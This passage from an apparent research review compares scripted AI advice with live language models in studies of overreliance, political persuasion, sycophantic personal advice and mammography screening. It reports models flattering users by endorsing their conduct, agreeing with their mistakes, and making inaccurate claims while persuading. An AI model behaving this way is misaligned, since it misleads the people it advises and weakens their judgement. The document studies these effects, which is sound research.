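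Those models are now out of date, and their error rates no longer describe the models people use. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models on questions from four well-known sets. The best model was wrong on 7.7 percent of them, so a script with 25 percent errors is wrong about three times as often as that model was on these questions. All 15 models got the same 3.3 percent of the questions wrong, and these made up about 43 percent of the best model's errors. That share rests on 16 questions, and the answer key may be wrong on some of them.

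Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures, because a model that can't produce the answer may still pick the right letter. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the answer options, 12.7 percent of them got no correct answer from any model tested. Questions to a chatbot usually have no options either, so these results are probably closer than multiple-choice results to what users encounter.

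Kohli expresses the same problem as a number of independent opinions. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For the nine models, φ was 0.391, which gives 9/4.13, or 2.2 votes. Nine people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of sentences that Kohli used. The comparison flatters the people somewhat. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. The consequences of agreement are easier to see. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. With independent errors, about 0.01 percent would have been.

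Choosing a second model from another company helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models on choosing the better of two answers, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Gorbett and colleagues, who read the models' judgements from their internal activity, found lower correlations across model families than within them (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. This is because the correlation affects only the second term of the formula. The first term depends on how often each model is wrong, so a second model that errs more often can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation.

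*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far each model's responses deviated from a standard, not whether they were correct. The correlation between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks was only 0.12, while the weaker models in the same comparison averaged 0.90 with one another. Researchers who need the correlation for a particular task will have to measure it on that task.

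In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people each make 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people wanted a second date. Each person answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again. Answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one on incomes (73.7 against 70.6 percent) and dates (68 against 64 percent), but not significantly so on reoffending. Five advisers brought no further improvement.

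Agreement among the advisers had a strong effect. The table shows how often people with three advisers kept their correct answer when the majority was wrong.

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, and GPT-4o wrote only their explanations. The researchers selected trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases but differed in which cases they got wrong. If three such advisers erred independently, they would all be wrong on 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, of cases. If they shared every error, they would all be wrong on 30 percent. Language models probably fall in between, so their users would face a unanimous wrong panel more often than an experiment with deliberately varied advisers suggests.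 Such an experiment is likely to overestimate the benefit of a second AI opinion and underestimate the overreliance that comes with it.

### One error that reaches many users

When many people use the same few models, one mistake can affect all of their decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was an error. But when one firm's model wrongly ranks an applicant low, the next firm's model may do the same.

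It is harder to show that people absorb these errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT launched. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of language models, but this could be because both moved towards the truth, and the influence that remained after accounting for that was not statistically significant. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. People on Metaculus also forecast much better than the models did, so they had little reason to copy them.

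A scripted study gives many people the same errors, but each participant works alone. In an office, the colleague who checks a report may have asked the same model and received the same mistake. If participants never see each other's answers, an experiment can measure how often one person accepts a mistake, but not how often a second person then fails to catch it. Multiplying individual acceptance rates as if the two colleagues had received unrelated advice would underestimate how many errors get through.

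### Errors that read well

Scripted errors also sound different from a live model's. Participants in scripted studies often see a short recommendation, while a language model can surround a wrong answer with several paragraphs of orderly explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants read answers that three models had generated earlier, each with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

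The researchers then calculated how often a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that did not reach the reader.

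Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence helped people judge the answers. However, it did not make their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to replace an answer they doubted.

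These were replayed answers from models that are now old, and the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 percent of its set, but that figure is a poor guide to current accuracy. The gap between what a model can signal and what its users see may remain even if error rates have changed. When Shi and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with each answer in 2026, Sonnet's ratings scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68 on the same kind of test. Those ratings are useful only if the system shows them or words its answers to match.

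Wording alone can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists this rate by the answer's opening phrase. It was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". All the percentages in the list are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

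Zhou and colleagues' *Rel-A.I* (2024) included a comparison across subject areas with 50 participants, according to Wang and Hu's *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026). Participants saw a question and only the beginning of an AI's answer, then chose whether to use the full answer or look it up themselves. Averaged over five subject areas, they chose to use the AI's answer 87 percent of the time when its opening was confident, 54 percent when it was moderately sure and 9 percent when it was doubtful. The rate varied much less by subject area, from 83 percent for law to 90 percent for college mathematics when the opening was confident.

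Participants saw only scripted openings, so the experiment measured reliance but not overreliance. Wang and Hu tried to repeat it with language models in place of the participants. Even the closest model's rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points, so simulating the user does not seem to solve the problem of simulating the AI.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with responses from a fictional search engine. Expressions such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. The search engine's responses were also prepared in advance. Hedging lowered reliance both when the phrases were scripted and when real models wrote the text on instruction, so it is reasonable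 to expect the same effect with live models.

The size of the effect will depend on which errors a live model hedges. Suppose the averages from *Rel-A.I* also held for wrong answers. If a model stated 90 percent of its errors confidently and expressed doubt about the rest, people would follow 0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 9, or about 79 percent of its errors. If it expressed doubt about half, they would follow 48 percent. A script that states every error confidently would overestimate overreliance on the second model much more than on the first. A script with obvious errors would underestimate overreliance, as in the earlier example. Training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing, because people who miss a mistake may reward the answer that contains it.

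A live model can also give the right answer for the wrong reasons. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to identify architectural styles, some with AI advice and explanations. When correct advice came with incorrect explanations, people did worse both during the task and later, when they had to work without the AI. A study with scripted answers marked only as right or wrong would miss this harm.

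### Output that depends on the user

Most of these measurements come from scoring a model's first reply to fixed questions. In ordinary use, the conversation often continues after the first reply, and each later reply depends on what the user has typed.

Researchers can add branches to a script, but they soon have too many to write. If a user can send five kinds of message at each turn, a six-turn conversation needs 5 + 5² + … + 5⁶, or 19,530, different replies. Replaying a real conversation doesn't solve this, because its replies respond to another user's messages. Even a complete set of branches would contain the researchers' guesses about what the model would say, which they needed the study to find out.

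When users can ask a live model follow-up questions, overreliance can be higher or lower than a script suggests. In an invented example, 100 people receive the same wrong answer, and 60 would accept it if they saw nothing more. Forty of the 100 ask whether the model is sure, including 15 who would otherwise have accepted the answer, so 45 people accept it without asking. If the model corrects itself for 25 of the 40 and defends its mistake to the other 15, and 12 of those 15 believe the defence, 57 people accept the wrong answer in total. If it corrects itself for only 5 and persuades 28 of the other 35, the total is 73, even though the users and the first error are the same. Researchers who use a live model also have to decide whether an error that the model later corrects still counts as wrong advice, a question that doesn't arise with a script.

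A model's tendency to agree with its user makes its errors more correlated with the user's. In the earlier example, the person errs on 30 percent of cases, the model errs on 20 percent, and the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the person now states an answer first, and the model switches to that answer in a quarter of the cases where the person is wrong and the model would have been right. This adds 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 6 percent of cases, to both the model's errors and the errors they share. The model is now wrong on 26 percent of cases and both are wrong on 12 percent, so the person is right on 54 percent of the model's errors, down from 70 percent. A test that puts the questions neutrally would still find an error rate of 20 percent. A script can include flattering replies, and experiments have measured how people respond to them, but it can't include agreement with mistakes that its writer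 didn't foresee.

Instructions can also change how closely a model's errors correlate with people's. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to reason as a contrarian, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.50 on future events, and from 0.22 to −0.34 on social science experiments. Most of their other instructions made little difference. A correlation measured with one set of instructions may therefore not hold when a company or user gives the model different ones.

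An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may adjust its answers to a user's job, opinions or preferred level of detail, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. A script gives everyone the same text. Experiments with live models often leave out personalisation too, because each participant starts with an empty history. They can show how people respond to a new assistant, but not to one that has adapted to them over months. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess, because personal details might make a wrong answer more persuasive or might help the model avoid the error.

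Byun and Wilder say that people are uncertain how good an AI's predictions are partly because models constantly change. Suppose a pharmacist has learned that an assistant handles adult doses well but often gets children's doses wrong. After an update, it may be good at both, making some of her checks unnecessary, or it may have begun to make mistakes with adult doses, which she no longer checks. A script whose errors follow one pattern throughout would overstate how useful her learning is. Researchers could test this by changing the pattern halfway through a study without telling participants. With a live model, they can record its version and instructions and keep every transcript, so that others can later put the same questions to its successor and see which errors remain.

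## Fixed text compared with live conversation

Several experiments have compared fixed text with live conversation by giving some people a message to read and letting others talk to a model about the same subject. Most are about political persuasion, and one important set is about advice on personal conflicts. None measures overreliance, but they are the closest available tests of whether an effect found with fixed text transfers to a live model. Conversation has persuaded people about politics about as much as text or more, but the effects of personal advice were smaller in conversation.

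### Conversation against a 200-word message

By far the largest comparison is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with British adults and a total sample of 76,977. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them to take one side of a political issue. The experiments covered 707 issues. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

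In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation 3.60 points more. The paper reports these gains as 41 and 52 percent, although 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1. A study that tested only the messages would have found the right direction but underestimated the effect of conversation by about a third.

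Hackenburg and colleagues call this result conclusive, and with samples this large chance is an unlikely explanation. But the groups differed in more than format. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read. Participants also averaged seven turns, although they needed only two to get paid. The total difference is enough for a campaign choosing between a short leaflet and a chatbot, but a researcher who wants to know whether a longer and better-informed script would have correctly predicted the chatbot's effect needs to know what caused the difference. These experiments also don't show whether people would hold such conversations unpaid, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that such conversations rarely arise in ordinary use.

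### Information or interaction

The information that models supply explains part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims generally persuaded more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim.

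The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims. If the 200-word messages had contained none, the extra claims would account for about 1.7 points at 0.30 points per claim, or roughly half of the advantage of conversation. The messages presumably did contain some, which lowers the estimate. But the average covers many different models, and the strongest may have made far more claims. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 per conversation when its instructions called for evidence, and 12 extra claims would be enough to explain the whole 3.60-point advantage. The figure of 0.30 is also only a correlation across strategies that differ in other ways, so information could explain anything from a small part of the advantage to all of it.

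*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the emphasis on information. The number of checkable claims accounted for much of the AI's advantage over the experts, and human persuaders who made more claims also tended to persuade more. Both the humans and the AI held conversations, so interaction itself can't explain the difference between them.

Interaction may still add something when the facts are the same. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an essay, a chatbot conversation and a text-based game that presented the same five arguments and supporting facts for recycling or public transport. Participants could not finish the chat until the chatbot had covered all five arguments. The chatbot made the topic seem more important to people and got better ratings than the other formats. However, these results were self-reported,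 and the researchers did not equalise the time people spent on each format. Players of the game, which was also interactive, thought they had learned less than essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz a day later. Whether interaction helps therefore depends on the kind of interaction and the outcome measured.

A live model can also adapt to the person it is talking to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the models details about participants, such as their initial opinions and the reasons for them, added only 0.43 points. But this doesn't show how much answering a user's objections helps, because the models could do that in every conversation. A group that saw replayed conversations could have measured this, but none of the studies compared here had one.

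### Experiments in which text did as well

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position. It wrote some participants a general message and others a message tailored to their background and views. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case, and a fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions meant to lead people to persuade themselves. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

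Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration its effect did not differ significantly from zero. In these interviews, the model had instructions not to introduce new arguments, so participants got interaction with almost no information. The weak result fits the idea that much of the persuasive effect comes from information.

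Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared text with both human and AI persuaders. Walter recruited Americans who had taken a side on whether the country should admit fewer immigrants, and tried to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. One group of 287 talked to GPT-4o. Another 283 people talked to a fellow participant from the opposite side, who could earn a dollar by changing their minds. The remaining 277 read a list of ten arguments, five for each side, which was also available to the model and the human persuaders.

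Walter reports that all three formats reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them. In the detailed results, however, the text produced the largest change, AI conversation produced a smaller one, and the change after human conversation was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). After adjustment for starting opinions and other characteristics, people in both conversation groups finished about 0.13 points further from the middle than the readers did, a marginally significant difference.

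This experiment had no untreated group, so some people might have moved towards the middle anyway. Walter's earlier experiment, on American support for Ukraine, gives an idea of how many. Its control chatbot was instructed to strengthen people's existing opinions, but 9 percent of its users still moved towards the middle, and 7 percent moved away. The comparison between the three formats in the immigration experiment is still fair, because Walter assigned people to them at random. But the 10-point change over time includes any movement that would have happened anyway, so the persuasive effect could be smaller.

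People enjoyed the AI conversation more than the text and felt that it addressed their own concerns better. Neither rating predicted a change of opinion once Walter controlled for how much people felt they had learned and how much they trusted the source. Researchers who relied on ratings of the experience would have concluded that the conversation was more persuasive.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) tested 200 people in Hebrew on five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Participants either read a paragraph on each question or discussed all five on Telegram, a messaging service. The paragraphs and messages came from either a person or a GPT-4 bot, and participants knew which. With the bot, people changed 18.4 percent of their answers after reading and 19.2 percent after talking. With a human, the figures were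 21.2 and 23.6 percent. None of the differences was significant.

Havin and Kleinman's data are too weak to support their firm conclusion that format makes no meaningful difference. Each group of 50 people gave 250 answers in total. Even if the answers were independent, the 95 percent interval for the bot's 0.8-point difference between talking and reading would run from about −6 to +8 points. The measure also counts every changed answer, including changes away from the other party's view. The bot's opinions were random, so it often agreed with participants from the start. Without an untreated group, nobody can tell how many answers would have changed if people had simply seen the questions twice.

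Evidence from health is also inconclusive. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) reports a randomised trial on vaccinating children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Neither of the two chatbots tested made parents significantly more interested in follow-up material than ordinary public health text did. For one chatbot, the odds of interest were 1.52 times those for the text, with a 95 percent interval from 0.79 to 2.93, which includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight comparisons that used single messages and four that used conversation. It measured how models performed relative to human persuaders, so it would not have shown whether conversation made both more persuasive.

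### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments gave readers and talkers different amounts of material, and the results mostly follow those differences.

| Study | What readers received | What happened in conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One 200-word message | Seven turns and nine minutes on average | Conversation persuaded more |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message | Six turns, with similar core arguments | No clear difference |
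| Walter | All ten arguments on a list | Typically four of the ten with AI, two with a human | No significant difference; largest change with text |
| Havin and Kleinman | Five short paragraphs | Open-ended discussion of the same five questions | No significant difference |

Conversation did best where it probably gave people much more information than the text, and text did slightly better than conversation where readers got the whole list of arguments. Four studies are too few to establish this pattern. Walter's text may also have had an advantage because a list with five arguments on each side seems well suited to moving people towards the middle. Such a list might work less well for winning them over to one side.

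In Walter's AI conversations, people who heard more arguments changed their opinions less, which seems to contradict the information account. But in the Ukraine experiment, the model had instructions to end the conversation only once the participant was convinced. If the model had the same instructions in the immigration experiment, people would have heard more arguments because they resisted. The correlation can't distinguish this explanation from one in which too many arguments made the AI less persuasive.

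The disagreement between Hackenburg and colleagues and Argyle and colleagues also depends on whether the gain from conversation is expressed in points or as a proportion of the text's effect. If conversation always added about 3 points, Argyle and colleagues would very probably have noticed, since they estimate that they could detect differences above about 1.5 points. If it instead added about half of the text's effect, a 3-point effect would rise to 4.5 points, and the 1.5-point gain would be at the limit of what they could detect. Their data give no sign of such a gain, and in some comparisons the single messages did better, but the two papers contradict each other less than their summaries suggest.

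Argyle and colleagues also kept their conversations short. Participants had to complete exactly six turns, and no version took longer than a few minutes. The study used GPT-4, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared messages and conversations from newer models. The choice of model matters a great deal. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasive effect by 3.50 points, which is about as much as was gained by using a conversation instead of a message.

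Fixed text can also differ from a live model in accuracy. Walter checked the facts in the Ukraine chatbot's arguments beforehand, as a careful scriptwriter would. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Such differences in accuracy probably affect how much harm persuasion does more than how strong it is. A different model, told explicitly to make up information, was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use evidence.

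### Flattering advice in vignettes and live chat

The findings differ for personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed what users had done 49 percent more often than humans did when replying to requests for advice. They then tested the effects of this affirmation in three experiments with about 800 Americans each.

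Two of these experiments used vignettes. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose disputes in which forum users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one prepared reply that either endorsed or criticised the imagined behaviour. One experiment also varied the reply's tone, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. The other also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

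In the third experiment, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a live model for eight turns. The researchers had made the model sycophantic for one group and non-sycophantic for the other. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's answers were than the other group's on seven-point scales.

| Difference made by sycophancy | Vignettes, varying tone | Vignettes, varying source | Live chat |
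|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every effect kept its direction in live chat and was statistically significant. The effects on people's judgement of their own behaviour shrank most. The effect on the sense of being right was half as large as in the vignettes that varied tone, and the effect on willingness to repair the conflict was almost two thirds smaller. The effect on trust in the adviser's ability hardly changed.

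The two vignette experiments also had different results. The experiment on source reused the neutral replies from the experiment on tone, with only small changes in procedure, but sycophancy's effect on participants' sense of being right was 0.52 points smaller. The published intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.46 points for that difference, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. Neither tone nor stated source had a significant effect on this judgement, which leaves the gap unexplained. Sycophancy had larger effects on ratings of the reply and the adviser in the experiment on source, so its participants were not less responsive overall.

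The effect on the sense of being right was also 0.52 points smaller in live chat than in the vignettes that varied source. This difference was no larger than the one between the vignette experiments. The effect on willingness to repair the conflict dropped by 0.55 points from fixed text to live chat, compared with 0.30 between the vignette experiments.

### What else changed between the experiments

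The smaller effects cannot be attributed to conversation, because so much else changed at the same time. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked people for conflicts that were ambiguous, so that their opinions could change, and fairly minor, to avoid distressing them.

| Feature | Vignettes | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict | Imagined | The participant's own |
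| Who was at fault | The participant's character, according to forum users | Unclear |
| Length of the exchange | One reply | Eight turns |
| Sycophantic treatment | A reply that always endorsed the behaviour | A model that endorsed behaviour about as often as commercial models do |

Some of these changes could have strengthened the effect of sycophancy, while others weakened it. Eight flattering turns might well influence people more than one. But if the live model endorsed only some participants' behaviour, the group average would include people who received little flattery. Suppose it endorsed 70 percent of them and raised their sense of being right by 1.5 points, with no effect on the rest. The average effect would be 1.05 points, almost exactly what Cheng and colleagues found, even though the effect on flattered participants was about as large as in one of the vignette experiments. The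 70 percent is invented, but the example shows how the mix of replies alone could produce the result.

Cheng and colleagues report each difference both in points and as a percentage of the non-sycophantic group's rating, so the average ratings can be calculated. After non-sycophantic replies, people rated themselves in the right at about 3.3 and 3.6 in the vignette experiments and 4.2 in live chat. After sycophantic replies, the averages were nearly the same in all three experiments, at 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2. The effect was smaller in live chat because participants who got non-sycophantic replies rated their own conduct more favourably there than in the vignette experiments.

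People may defend themselves more readily when the conflict is their own. They may also have been in the right more often than the vignette characters, all of whom forum users had blamed. The experiments can't show whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them, because they had no neutral reply. The researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Willingness to repair the conflict followed a different pattern. It averaged about 5.2, 4.9 and 4.9 after non-sycophantic replies, and about 3.7, 3.9 and 4.4 after sycophantic ones. The difference was mostly among participants who received sycophantic replies, who were more willing to make amends in a real relationship than in an imagined one. No single factor, such as greater defensiveness, explains both outcomes.

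Another group, who described their own conflict and then read a single reply to it, would have helped to separate these possibilities. Comparing this group with the live-chat group would have isolated the effect of continuing the conversation, and comparing it with the vignette groups would have shown how much it matters that the conflict is real.

### When people think the adviser is human

In the vignette experiment that varied the stated source, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. The label did not significantly affect how far participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. It also did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either measure.

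People rated the same replies higher when they believed a human rather than an AI had written them, by 0.64 points for quality, 0.56 for trust in the adviser's ability and 1.09 for trust in the adviser's integrity. They were also more willing to ask the adviser again. However, the advice appeared to influence them just as much when they believed it came from an AI.

In Wizard-of-Oz studies, therefore, if participants see through the deception, their trust ratings may be badly wrong even when the advice still influences their judgement in the usual way. With about 200 people for each combination of label and reply, the experiment could easily have missed a half-point change in the effect of sycophancy, so the null result doesn't rule one out. The experiment also tested only a single written reply, and a label might matter more or less over an eight-turn conversation.

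### No common conversion factor

No single multiplier converts fixed-text effects into live-conversation effects across these studies. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a factor of about 1.5, while Argyle and colleagues' results suggest a factor close to 1. Multiplying the effects in Cheng and colleagues' vignettes by 1.5 would predict that sycophancy raises the sense of being right by 2.3 or 3.1 points in live chat, but the measured effect was 1.03. The ratio also varies between outcomes within Cheng and colleagues' work. The live effect ranges from 37 percent of the effect in the vignettes that varied tone, for willingness to repair the conflict, to 91 percent, for trust in the adviser's ability.

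Fixed text can understate effects on political opinion and overstate effects on how people judge their own behaviour. The size of the error depends on how much information the text leaves out, what people have at stake and which outcome the researchers measure. A vignette experiment on sycophancy is good evidence that flattering advice makes people surer of themselves, but measuring how much surer requires live conversation.

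## Field trials and records of systems in use

Breast cancer screening allows an unusually close comparison of simulated and real AI because radiologists have worked with both. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment with simulated AI, radiologists read far fewer mammograms correctly when the AI ratings were wrong. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using a real AI system found more cancers than those without one, and raised no more false alarms.

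### False ratings and a screening trial

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. For each image, it suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for rating how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

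| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience reduced the gap but didn't close it. The gap is between results on two different sets of images, so it equals the harm done by wrong suggestions only if both sets were equally hard to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

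A later experiment used a commercial AI product's real mistakes and added a baseline without AI. AuntMinnie's 2026 news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham gave ten readers 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The AI was wrong on 28 of the cases. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Real AI errors, and not only simulated ones, can therefore mislead radiologists.

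The 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked gave the opposite result. Readers correctly passed 21 percent of them when reading alone and 39 percent when reading with the AI. On one normal image, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did after the AI showed three marks with suspicion scores of 10 to 35 percent. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Familiarity may also have helped, since everyone read with the AI second, but it can't explain why they found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed than they had found alone.

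*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole screening procedure tested in the Swedish trial. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to read the images before switching the marks on. They were also told to call women back for further tests if the examination was among the riskiest 1 percent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

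Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct negative result. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that range was below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance, so they could conclude that AI support was not more than 20 percent worse. They could not conclude that it reduced interval cancers, because the range included 1.

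Radiologists in the AI group also did 44 percent fewer readings. The gain in detection could have come from the marks, the risk scores, the instruction about the riskiest cases or the extra attention that a lighter workload allows. The trial can't separate these causes, but a health service adopting the whole procedure doesn't need to know which of them produced the gain.

### How harm from errors can coexist with a net benefit

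The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues concerns what happens when the AI is wrong. The Swedish trial measured the overall result of using an AI that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The sum used earlier for the cognitive forcing designs can combine the two. If q is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, the net change in accuracy is

N = (1 − q)b − qh

where b is the number of percentage points people gain when the AI is right, and h is the number they lose when it is wrong, both compared with working alone. N is positive as long as q is below b/(b + h).

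Suppose that people gain 5 points of accuracy from correct advice and lose 40 from wrong advice. Advice then improves their accuracy overall if the AI is wrong in fewer than 11 percent of cases. At the 30 percent error rate in Dratsch and colleagues' main set of images, the AI would lower accuracy by 8.5 points. At 5 percent, it would raise accuracy by 2.75 points, although each error would do just as much harm. So a large h from an experiment is consistent with a positive N from a trial.

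Accepting an AI's wrong negative results also does less harm when radiologists miss the same cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied software certified for sale in Europe to past Norwegian examinations, which pairs of radiologists had originally read without it. There were 7,789 cancers, of which the radiologists had found 5,977 at screening. The other 1,812 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings. If the software had declared the 70 percent of examinations with the lowest scores negative, it would have missed 732 cancers, or 9.4 percent of the total. But the radiologists had found only 107 of those 732, so accepting all of the software's negative results would have made them miss another 1.4 percent of the total.

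The possible gain was larger, because the software placed 344 of the interval cancers among the 3 percent of examinations it rated most suspicious. Finding them all would have raised detection by 4.4 percentage points, and finding about a third would have made up for losing the 107. Radiologists might not have recognised even that many, because some interval cancers are barely visible, or not yet present, at the time of screening.

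In the Nottingham experiment, readers working alone found 71 percent of the cancers that the AI missed. In the Norwegian records, pairs of radiologists found 15 percent of the cancers that the AI missed there. The systems, thresholds and reading procedures were different, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, if people would have found only 15 percent without help, their detection rate can't fall by 32 points, as it did in Nottingham. An experiment with many cancers that people find and the AI misses will exaggerate the harm in a screening programme, as will a script with randomly placed errors.

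*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of this harm in practice. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The AI assessed every woman's images and labelled just over half of the examinations "normal", but only radiologists who had chosen to use the AI viewer could see the labels. If a radiologist using the viewer judged an image normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look.

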